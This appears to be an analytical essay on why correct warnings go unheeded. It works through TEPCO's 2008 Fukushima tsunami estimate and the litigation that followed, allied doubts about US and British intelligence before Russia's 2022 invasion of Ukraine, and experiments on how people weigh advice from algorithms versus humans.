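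In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 could produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*. TEPCO had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres, and the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

TEPCO's executives noted that experts disagreed about the assessment behind the calculation, but did not say that the calculation itself was wrong. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. According to a statement by Greens Japan (2025), a political party that supports the shareholders who later sued, the company took no protective measures in the meantime.

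On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent waves as high as 14 metres into the plant and disabled its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The warning had correctly identified the danger but not its cause. The earthquake released around eleven times as much energy as the one in TEPCO's calculation, and the close match between the predicted and actual wave heights was partly luck.

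### Further study as a form of dismissal

If a manager orders further study of a warning and the plant keeps running without extra protection until the study is finished, the warning has no more effect in the meantime than if he had rejected it. Yet he does not have to call it false, and can even appear to take it seriously.

Further study can still be the right choice if its result could change the decision and the danger during the study is small. TEPCO's defenders can argue that both conditions were met. A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about 0.2 per cent a year, so the chance of the earthquake happening between the summer of 2008 and March 2011 was only about 0.5 per cent.

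A Tokyo court later put the damage to TEPCO at about 13.3 trillion yen, so a 0.5 per cent risk meant an expected loss of roughly 70 billion yen. Someone who thought the assessment only half likely to be right should have used half that figure, 35 billion. Expert disagreement justified reducing the estimate, but not treating the risk as zero. A sea wall would probably have taken too long to build. Watertight doors and emergency power supplies on higher ground would have been much cheaper, and TEPCO could have started on them while the engineers' society did its work.

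The rough calculation assumes that any such earthquake would have caused the accident and that these measures would have prevented it, which nobody can be sure of. But it does show why believing the assessment and waiting for better science were not the only options.

### The parliamentary inquiry

In 2012, an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. If so, the open question in 2008 was how likely such a tsunami was.

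The inquiry's best-known explanation, given in the chairman's introduction to the English edition, is a Japanese culture of "reflexive obedience". This is too broad, because the government seismologists who issued the assessment and the engineers who calculated the 15.7 metres belonged to the same culture. It also does not account for what happened to Thiokol's engineers in Utah, which was very similar. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency offered a narrower explanation, pointing to misplaced faith in the safety of nuclear power and unclear responsibilities among regulators.

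### Whether the warning was credible enough to bind anyone

Japanese courts have considered the 2002 assessment in three kinds of case, and they have not all asked the same question.

| Who was on trial | What the courts had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Three former executives, for criminal negligence** | Whether they could have foreseen the tsunami | Acquitted in 2019; the Supreme Court upheld this in March 2025 |
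| **Former executives, sued by shareholders** | Whether they had failed in their duty to TEPCO | Liable for 13.3 trillion yen in July 2022; not liable in June 2025 |
| **The state, sued by evacuees** | Whether using its powers would have prevented the accident | Lower courts divided; not liable in the Supreme Court in June 2022 |

The acquittals are weak evidence that the warning deserved to be ignored, because a criminal conviction requires an especially strong case. Maeda (2025), a law professor, considered the Supreme Court's decision an expected application of existing negligence case law. The trial court also assumed that only a plant shutdown would certainly have prevented the accident, and asked whether the assessment was reliable enough to require one.

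The evacuees' cases provide even less evidence about the warning, because a government can win without showing that anyone was right to doubt the assessment. In 2018 a Tokyo court held that the state and TEPCO could have prevented the disaster with better precautions. In December 2023 the High Court reversed the finding against the state, reasoning that a sea wall based on the estimates of the time would not have stopped the flood, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. A month later, in another case, the same court held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, according to a summary published by the Ministry of Justice.

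Later cases have followed the same course. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine evacuee lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. In August, 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the state, nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports. Courts in Osaka and Tokyo rejected the state's liability on 2 September and 28 October, and the Tokyo court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 plaintiffs about 63 million yen, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). TEPCO's payments do not show that it should have believed the warning either, because a nuclear operator must compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, as Jiji Press (2026) notes in its report on the Osaka ruling.

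The shareholders' lawsuit tested the warning most directly, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about it. The district court found the assessment scientifically reliable and held that the executives had to act on it, for example by making the buildings watertight. The High Court's presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment but that it was not a sufficient basis for rushing into construction work, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not consider the predictions "pressing data" that required immediate action.

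The disagreement is partly about the science and partly about what the executives would have had to do. A warning too weak to justify closing a power station may still be strong enough to justify better doors. The High Court ruled that the law did not oblige the executives to act, but the law sets a lower standard than acting wisely. The shareholders then said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

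## Disbelief of American and British warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

In late 2021 the United States and Britain warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. Other governments had to decide how far to trust the two countries because they could check only part of the evidence, whereas TEPCO's executives could examine the calculation behind their tsunami warning. Russia had annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and had backed separatists in the eastern Donbas region ever since. French and German officials and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, nevertheless doubted that Russia would invade. It did so on 24 February 2022, from the north, east and south.

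A sender's past mistakes lower the likelihood ratio of its next warning. In a hypothetical example, an ally puts the chance of an invasion at 10 per cent and expects Washington to warn of 90 per cent of real invasions. If it also expects Washington to give a warning in 10 per cent of cases where no invasion is coming, a warning raises its estimate to 50 per cent. If past errors lead it to expect false warnings in 30 per cent of those cases, a warning raises its estimate only to 25 per cent.

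The expense of acting on a warning should affect how likely an attack must be before a government acts, but not how likely the government thinks an attack is. In practice the two are hard to separate. Europe depended on Russian gas, and Ukraine's economy was fragile, so believing the warning meant facing very expensive choices. A government in that position may find the warning harder to believe, or may say it doubts the warning when it really objects to the response.

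### What Washington and London knew and disclosed

American intelligence agencies noticed Russian troops massing near Ukraine in April 2021. Most of the soldiers later returned to their bases, though The Intercept (2022) reports that some troops and equipment stayed near the border. President Biden met Vladimir Putin in June, and the White House thought the crisis was over. The episode gave doubters a reason to treat the next build-up as a bluff, much as the alarm of spring 1973 had in Israel.

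That autumn, some Russian units did not go home after a large exercise. By mid-October, according to the US Army War College study *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), Biden's advisers had intercepts, satellite images and human-source reports pointing to an attack on several fronts. They expected Russia to try to take Kyiv within days and replace Zelensky with a friendly government. *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion* (Stars and Stripes, 2022) reports that Britain independently verified the American assessments.

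The two governments passed on their warnings in stages, some privately and some in public.

| Date | Warning | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| **30–31 October 2021** | Biden shares some details of the intelligence | The leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy |
| **2 November** | Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, describes strong signs of a large invasion | Zelensky |
| **Mid-November** | Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, gives a classified briefing | Ambassadors of NATO's 30 members |
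| **3 December** | US officials describe plans for an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops | The public, through The Washington Post |
| **12 January 2022** | William Burns, the CIA director, describes a drive on Kyiv from Belarus and a plan to seize Hostomel airport | Zelensky |
| **14 January – 3 February** | The US and Britain describe Russian plots to fake a pretext and install a new government in Kyiv | The public |
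| **18 February** | Biden says he is convinced that Putin has decided to invade | The public |
| **22 February** | US officials give details of Russian units, targets and the order of the attack | Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, who alerts Zelensky |

The White House chose what it wanted to publish, and the intelligence agencies decided what they could declassify. The agencies would not reveal their sources or methods, because even a carefully edited report might help Russia work out whom the Americans were listening to. They also kept most of the raw intelligence from allies.

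The United States and Britain published the intelligence to unite the allies and spoil any pretext Russia invented. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary-general, also hoped it would make an invasion less likely. It failed to prevent one, and *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI on the day of the invasion, argues that leaks alone could never have done so. Blinken believed the disclosures had at least delayed Putin. If he was right, some of the predicted dates that passed without an attack may have been correct when the agencies gave them, but nobody outside the Kremlin can check this. Much of the inside account comes from American officials who gave interviews after events had proved them right.

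### How Paris and Berlin judged the warning

Of the four leaders Biden briefed in October, only the British prime minister thought an invasion was plausible. At Haines's briefing, French and German officials asked why Russia would invade and said that the Russian forces present would struggle to occupy Ukraine. The ambassadors of Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment.

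General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later explained that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought the Russians "had other options". *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that French military intelligence had a clear picture of the build-up but expected any attack to wait for better weather. It changed its assessment on the evening before the invasion because of intelligence from allies. Its director, General Eric Vidaud, lost his post soon afterwards.

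In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said that Russia was prepared to attack but that the decision had "not yet been made". This is weak evidence of disbelief, because Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had also said in December that Putin had not decided, and this remained the main American view into January. Kahl reportedly told Burns in February, just before the attack, that it "was not going to happen", which is better evidence. Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, did not believe Blinken either.

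Kahl was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave quickly by car. The Moscow Times' *The World Missed the Warning of 2014 Ukraine Invasion* (2025) treats this as proof of Germany's poor intelligence. Kahl has said that he knew the dangers and went at Ukraine's request, so the trip is weaker evidence than his reported remark to Burns.

Some officials doubted the warning almost to the end. On 22 February Blinken called Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, to tell him the invasion was about to happen. Eckel's *How Did Everybody Get The Ukraine Invasion Predictions So Wrong?* quotes Borrell's later admission: "We did not believe that the war was coming".

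### The false claims about Iraq

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after wrongly claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) says their spies spent nearly two decades "in the doghouse" as a result. The two countries had made that mistake together, so their agreement about Ukraine was less reassuring than it would otherwise have been. Blinken told the United Nations on 17 February that he was "mindful that some have called into question our information" because of past errors.

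Iraq was an imperfect precedent. Anyone could see the Russian troops in commercial satellite pictures, whereas outsiders had no comparable view of Iraq's supposed weapons. The American government also had less reason to exaggerate, because Biden had said early on that the United States would not fight Russia in Ukraine (Michigan Public, 2022). Stalin had a stronger reason to suspect Churchill's motives in 1941, when Britain badly needed the Soviet Union in the war. But allies in 2021 had to take the evidence of Putin's intentions on trust, and the memory of Iraq was a fair reason to be cautious about it.

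It is much less clear that Iraq changed anyone's conclusion, because the evidence comes largely from Americans describing other people's doubts. Burkhard stressed the cost of an invasion, while Kahl said that the Americans and British had been "a little more courageous" and had got the date wrong earlier. Officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden had told allies it could come on 16 February. These wrong dates, like those in Stalin's files, were a poor reason to dismiss the whole warning, because the Russian forces were still there and still growing.

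### An invasion that looked irrational

Burkhard's argument about cost was common among experts. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed what analysts wrote that winter and found that those who thought an invasion unlikely mainly cited the damage it would do to Russia, its people and its regime. The belief that an invasion would be irrational is the best-supported explanation for the disbelief, because it appears both in experts' earlier forecasts and in what French and Ukrainian leaders said afterwards.

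The doubters were largely right that an invasion would do Russia great harm. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the doubters assumed that Putin expected the same harm and would give it as much weight as they did. Driedger and Polianskii think they underestimated his regime's growing willingness to take risks and how poorly it understood Ukrainian and Western views. *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the decision to invade was a risky but rational gamble, given what was known at the time.

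The size of the Russian force seemed at first to support the doubters. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) puts it at 90,000 troops in early November, about half the number in the plan that American officials described a month later. The French and German objection was therefore reasonable given the troops already present, but it did not account for those on their way. By February, Estonia's foreign intelligence service counted more than 150,000 and warned that they would be ready for a full-scale attack in the second half of the month.

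Many experts still thought this force was too small. On 24 January a group of Ukrainian military specialists called an invasion to capture most or all of the country "an adventure with no chance of success". They were right that it would fail. But unless Putin also thought the force was too small, its size didn't show that he would hold back, so this argument depended on the same assumption as the one about cost.

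A good opinion of Ukraine's army could make the warning harder to believe. American agencies expected Russia to win quickly, which made an invasion look like a sensible move for Putin. The French and Ukrainian doubters judged more accurately how badly it would go, so they found it harder to imagine that he would try. The Americans did not depend on this reasoning about Putin's chances, however, because they also had intelligence from inside the Russian leadership.

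### Evidence that allies could not check

As in 1941, the build-up of troops could have been either a bluff or preparation for an attack. Secret intelligence about Putin's plans could help distinguish the two, but it was the hardest evidence to share. When Kuleba pressed American officials for details in mid-November, he got none. NATO allies asked for more proof and received some. Zelensky complained that the Americans would not say more about their sources.

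Washington had good reason to be careful about what it shared with Kyiv, because Russia had agents inside Ukraine's security service, and several of the service's officers defected early in the invasion. If Washington had revealed a source in Moscow to convince Zelensky, it might have lost the source and any later warnings from it.

Secrecy probably made disbelief easier, but it does not explain well who believed the warning. Britain and Canada, which belong to the Five Eyes, a group of countries that share intelligence unusually closely, accepted it, but the Baltic states, which are not members, did too. Six weeks before the attack, Burns gave Zelensky details as specific as the name of an airport but did not convince him. However, French military intelligence did change its mind after receiving more intelligence, though by then Russian troops were also moving into their final positions.

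Even good Russian sources could have been misleading. American analysts noticed that Moscow had not shared the plan with the commanders who would carry it out, and that soldiers arriving near the border did not know they might be going to war. An agency listening to those commanders could have heard them say sincerely that no invasion was coming.

### Whether Zelensky believed the warning

On 28 January Zelensky told foreign reporters that Washington and the media were causing panic although there were "no tanks in the streets". Reuters' *Ukraine's president lashes out at too much 'panic' over Russia tensions* (2022) reports that he did not rule out a full-scale war but said he did not consider the situation more tense than before. He called "internal destabilisation" the biggest risk to the country, according to Euronews (2022). Ukraine Crisis Media Center (2022) reports his claim that talk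 of an imminent attack had already cost the economy 12.5 billion dollars.

These statements do not show what Zelensky believed. He might have said the same things while privately expecting an invasion, to keep people and money in the country. He later gave roughly this explanation, saying that sowing chaos beforehand would have made people flee and let the Russians "devour us". But he said this after the invasion, when it was a more flattering explanation than having been wrong.

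Zelensky's private words and actions are better evidence of what he believed. When Biden told him that Kyiv was the likely target, he reportedly answered, "No they aren't". He may have wanted Biden to stop issuing public warnings, but he had no need to calm the American president. General Valery Zaluzhny, the commander of Ukraine's armed forces, wanted to mobilise faster but met "political barriers". Zelensky has recalled that "we thought these were threats", and Gustafson and colleagues conclude that, until the attack began, his administration believed Russia was bluffing or would not dare to invade.

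Limited mobilisation alone does not prove that Zelensky disbelieved the warnings, because he also feared that a full call-up would give Putin an excuse to attack. Most likely, he thought a full invasion was possible but improbable, and sounded even calmer in public than he was. If he had expected an attack on Kyiv, he would have had a strong reason to reinforce it as quietly as he could. But Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the Donbas and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. At the start of the invasion, the Russians outnumbered the defenders there 12 to 1.

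Other Ukrainian officials disagreed with one another in public. On 20 November Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, predicted an attack in January or February and said his estimate of the timing was almost the same as the Americans'. According to War on the Rocks, the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said three days before the invasion that an attack was not imminent.

### Preparing without agreeing

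After about a month of briefings, NATO's members agreed that they could start planning in case the intelligence was right, even if they held different opinions of it. This was sensible even for an ally that put the chance of an invasion at only 25 per cent, since planning took little effort, as it had for Patton in 1944. Many of Biden's officials had served under President Obama in 2014, when the United States was slow to raise the alarm over Crimea, and they did not want to repeat the mistake.

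The Americans prepared responses to several kinds of attack, from a show of force to an occupation of the whole country. In December they sent specialists to Kyiv to search military and transport networks for Russian malware, and in January they approved a secure line between Ukraine's military and the American command in Germany. The intelligence also strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine NLAWs, light anti-tank missiles that later proved important.

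Ukraine's intelligence services were still somewhat sceptical, but they made contingency plans and held an exercise. It is hard to say how much these preparations helped, because Russia also planned badly. But Russia failed to destroy Ukraine's air force or air defences, and the airborne troops it sent to Hostomel suffered crippling losses. The direction of the attack surprised Ukraine, but unlike the Soviet Union in 1941, it did not lose a large part of its forces as a result.

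### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

The agencies that foresaw the invasion were wrong about what would happen next. American officials thought Russia could take Kyiv within days, and they reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Oleksiy Danilov, secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Burns has said that his analysts never doubted Ukrainians' determination to defend themselves. But Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment".

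Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* that mistaken pessimism about Ukraine's chances also limited the military aid it received before the invasion. They blame governments and outside experts, some of whom had argued for years that arming Ukraine was pointless because Russia would win too quickly for the weapons to help. Anyone who decided in February to trust the American agencies completely would have had good reason to give up on Kyiv.

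The agencies had much better evidence that Russia would invade than they had about how the war would go. They had learned of Russia's plans from inside its leadership, and they could count its tanks. But they had to judge how well the Russian army would fight and how hard Ukrainians would resist, and American intelligence knew more about Russia than about Ukraine. The rapid collapse of the Afghan government in 2021 may also have made analysts reluctant to be optimistic. Zelensky's government therefore had grounds to accept American warnings about Russian plans while doubting American forecasts of Ukrainian resistance, which it knew more about than the Americans did.

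## Experiments on whether people reject correct advice from algorithms

Historians rarely know how a leader treated all the true and false warnings from one source. Experimenters can record this because they decide which advice is correct, and they can also attribute the same advice to a person or to an algorithm. Their evidence is limited because most participants are students or people recruited online, who usually stand to lose no more than a small bonus.

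Some experimenters have found that people avoid algorithms, while others have found a preference for algorithms over human advisers. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each experiment compared the algorithm with and whether participants had already seen it make mistakes.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants chose whether to stake their pay on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, usually themselves. In three studies, participants predicted business students' class percentiles from details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw only the human forecasts, some saw both, and a control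 group saw neither.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of these 741 people saw it do better. Even those 610 chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, though in one study this difference could have been due to chance.

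Participants lost more confidence in the model after seeing its errors than in themselves after seeing their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only its forecasts. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results. This second difference was small enough to be due to chance, even though participants made larger errors than the model.

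Participants had good reason to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, but it missed a student's true position by about 23 percentile points on average. Always guessing the middle of the class would miss by about 25. The participants missed by about 27, so they had no reason to prefer their own estimates. That preference is harder to defend in the airline task, where the model missed by about four places and they missed by about eight.

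These participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, nearly all of them at least slightly wrong, so the studies do not isolate the effect of a single mistake. A slightly inaccurate numerical forecast also differs from a false warning. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, so part of the resistance may be to giving up control.

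### Preferring algorithms before any mistake

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They measured how far people moved towards advice after making a first estimate. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears advice of 170 and settles on 160 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, and all were then advised that it was 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. On average, participants moved their estimates 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when told it came from other people. The result was similar for forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the outcome of the attraction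 experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. They point out that the control groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, who had not seen the model perform either, chose it at least as often as they chose the human. On this reading, people start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it err. But Logg and colleagues also cite 1999 work by Dijkstra in which people continued to favour a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

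People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When people chose which estimate to stake their bonus on, 88 per cent chose an algorithm's over another participant's, and 66 per cent chose an algorithm's over their own. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be people overvaluing their own opinions, which would make them resist a human adviser too.

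People can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still trust algorithms too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people, and told others that it came from one person chosen at random. An average of 314 guesses is so much better than one guess that participants should have adopted the algorithm's advice almost completely, but they gave it a weight of only 34 per cent. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 24 per cent, although the best weight for one other person's guess is about 50 per cent.

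One of the experiments included 70 American national security professionals, whose work is closer to that of a leader's advisers. Most were government employees or contractors. They and 301 ordinary participants made the weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The ordinary participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the ordinary participants.

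The professionals disbelieved the advice, but apparently not because it came from an algorithm. The tasks may also have contributed. The advice on one forecast was badly wrong, putting the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12 per cent shortly before they happened, so ignoring it did not make anyone less accurate. The professionals still did worse over the three forecasts together. If the same habit carries over to warnings of attack, experienced officials may resist a correct warning from a machine for the same reason that they resist one from a colleague.

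### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn used a military task and a much larger sample of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

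In each round, participants gave an answer, usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They were most likely to change after advice from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they were more likely to change for an AI than for a human.

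Willingness to follow the AI's advice rose and then fell with knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer on that advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight aversion among those with the least background, then automation bias, then something closer to appropriate reliance. However, the people with the most background changed their answers least, and the rate of change does not measure whether they were right to change them.

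The study's accuracy results are only limited evidence on whether people reject correct advice. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the proportion of answer changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. This measure includes only people who changed their answers, so it leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer despite correct advice.

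Whether the researchers described the algorithm as well tested made little difference among people with below-average trust in AI, but a substantial difference among more trusting people. A good testing record may therefore be least persuasive to people who doubt AI.

Self-confidence also affected how often people followed an AI's advice. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers for an AI more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Participants followed a well-tested human analyst about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of their practice score. The best performers followed a well-tested AI about 20 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than they followed the well-tested human. This small difference is the experiment's clearest sign of resistance to algorithms as such.

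Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so over many rounds it was right about half the time, no better than chance when there are only two answers. Participants could hardly have known this, because they had feedback only in the practice rounds, and it was reasonable to give some credit to an adviser described as extensively tested. But those who ignored the advice were not rejecting a better judge than themselves. The experiment is much more informative about how people respond to a description of reliability than about how they respond to a machine that is reliably right.

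### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less often than the civilians did. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, Kahn and colleagues counted 20 cases among the cadets (3.9 per cent of trials) and 143 among the civilians (9.0 per cent). These percentages understate the problem because they include many trials in which the advice was correct. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice score, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

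The gap could be even wider, because wrong advice can mislead only participants whose first answer was right. In practice, the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets had more right answers to lose. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets who had the right answer and then received wrong advice switched about 11 per cent of the time, and civilians about 35 per cent. However, many of the civilians were practically guessing, which gave them less reason to keep their first answer.

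Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also more likely to be male and to be studying science or engineering.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials after advice from an AI and in 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The adviser's testing made more difference. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. A summary table in the same paper puts their overall rate at 14 per cent, about twice as high, without explaining the discrepancy, so the comparisons are more useful than the levels.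 The cadets followed the AI no less often than the human analyst, even though they had a lower opinion of AI than civilians did. In a questionnaire, slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, whereas far more civilians agreed than disagreed.

### The figure of 45 per cent

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, but these figures fail an arithmetic check. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from following bad advice did not make them more willing to follow good advice. If the figures were sound, they would be the strongest available evidence that future officers dismiss correct advice from machines.

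The experiment had five easier rounds, and four of its nine conditions involved an AI. The 236 cadets should therefore have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the 702 civilians about 1,560. In a task with two possible answers, random advice contradicts a person's first answer half the time, however skilled the person is.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected easier trials with AI advice** | about 524 | about 1,560 |
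| **Expected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer** | about 262 | about 780 |
| **Trials in the published analysis** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Trials with correct advice, if half of those** | about 258 | about 796 |
| **Trials classed as rejecting correct advice** | 229 | 718 |
| **Rejections as a share of trials with correct advice** | about 89% | about 90% |

The published totals are close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice, and about twice the number in which the AI could have contradicted the participant. The last row is a more serious problem, because a participant who keeps a first answer rejects correct advice only if that answer was wrong. For the cadets to have rejected 89 per cent of correct advice, at least 89 per cent of their first answers in those trials would have had to be wrong. People who guess are wrong half the time, and these cadets were wrong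 23 per cent of the time in the practice rounds. The time limit and hidden features must have made the real rounds harder, but not enough to make 89 per cent of first answers wrong.

The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted agreement as rejection. Kahn and colleagues defined following the advice as switching to match it. A cadet who answered "friendly", heard the AI say the same and kept the answer had not switched, and may have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The researchers do not say they did this, and they describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, so only the original data can settle the question.

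If this explanation is right, the two groups' similar figures mean very little. Participants received correct advice in about half of all trials, and switching was uncommon, so any group would have scored a little under 50 per cent. The finding that aversion was more common than automation bias would have the same cause.

Both the original figure for the cadets and a corrected one are too uncertain to use. If the cadets had about 258 trials with correct advice and their first answers were wrong in 23 per cent of them, they had a mistake to correct in about 59 trials. They switched in the 29 trials that the analysis did not class as rejections, so they would have rejected correct advice in about half of those 59. But if chance had produced 271 trials with correct advice, the same method would give about a third, and with 245 it would give about 70 per cent.

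Even an accurate count of rejections would not show why participants rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a participant may keep an answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the AI. The cadets responded nearly equally to human and AI advice, which fits that explanation better than it fits aversion to algorithms.

### Answering before or after the advice

In the aircraft experiments and most of those by Logg and colleagues, participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice. People searching for camouflaged soldiers in the study by Dzindolet and colleagues also answered first, and they under-relied on their detector. This order could therefore produce a good deal of rejection in the other experiments too, whoever gave the advice. Showing people the AI's answer at the start might lead to less rejection and more automation bias.

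### False warnings in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao used the other order and found a good deal of automation bias. In this experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people imagined five nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the probability that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw an assessment that Tao had written to suit the experiment but presented as the work of an AI trained on military data.

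After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI's assessments were reasonable throughout. For another, the AI once gave a plainly excessive estimate of the danger in a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

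| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| **AI with no earlier failure** | 31.4% |
| **No AI** | 8.8% |
| **AI with one earlier failure** | 9.1% |

With 113 participants, these percentages work out at 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The numbers are small, but Tao found the increase in the first group statistically significant. The increase also fits a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which reported that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

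Most people in the first group still declined to launch. Across the whole experiment, participants tended to launch when they put the chance of an enemy launch above roughly 61 per cent. The AI's estimate of 67 per cent was slightly above that threshold, so many participants who did not launch had probably discounted it, even though the group's average estimate of the risk rose.

It is unclear how much of this had to do with AI. The study had no group that received advice from a human expert, and Tao accepts that such advice might have swayed people just as much. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and deciding on a nuclear strike in a survey is very different from deciding on a real one.

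In the group that had seen the AI raise one false alarm, its next alarm had no measurable effect. These participants launched about as often as people without an AI, and the AI's assessment did not significantly raise their estimates of the danger. Tao describes this as inoculation against automation bias and recommends showing operators such failures in training.

In the fifth crisis the warning was false, so ignoring it was right. Participants could have ignored it either because they had learned to check the AI against the indicators or because they had stopped listening to it. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would believe a true warning from this AI before seeing it fail. Afterwards, careful checkers might still believe 55 per cent of true warnings, while people who had stopped listening might believe 10 per cent. Both groups could reject nearly all false warnings. In signal detection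 terms, the experiment cannot distinguish better discrimination from a higher cut-off, because it measured only responses to a false alarm.

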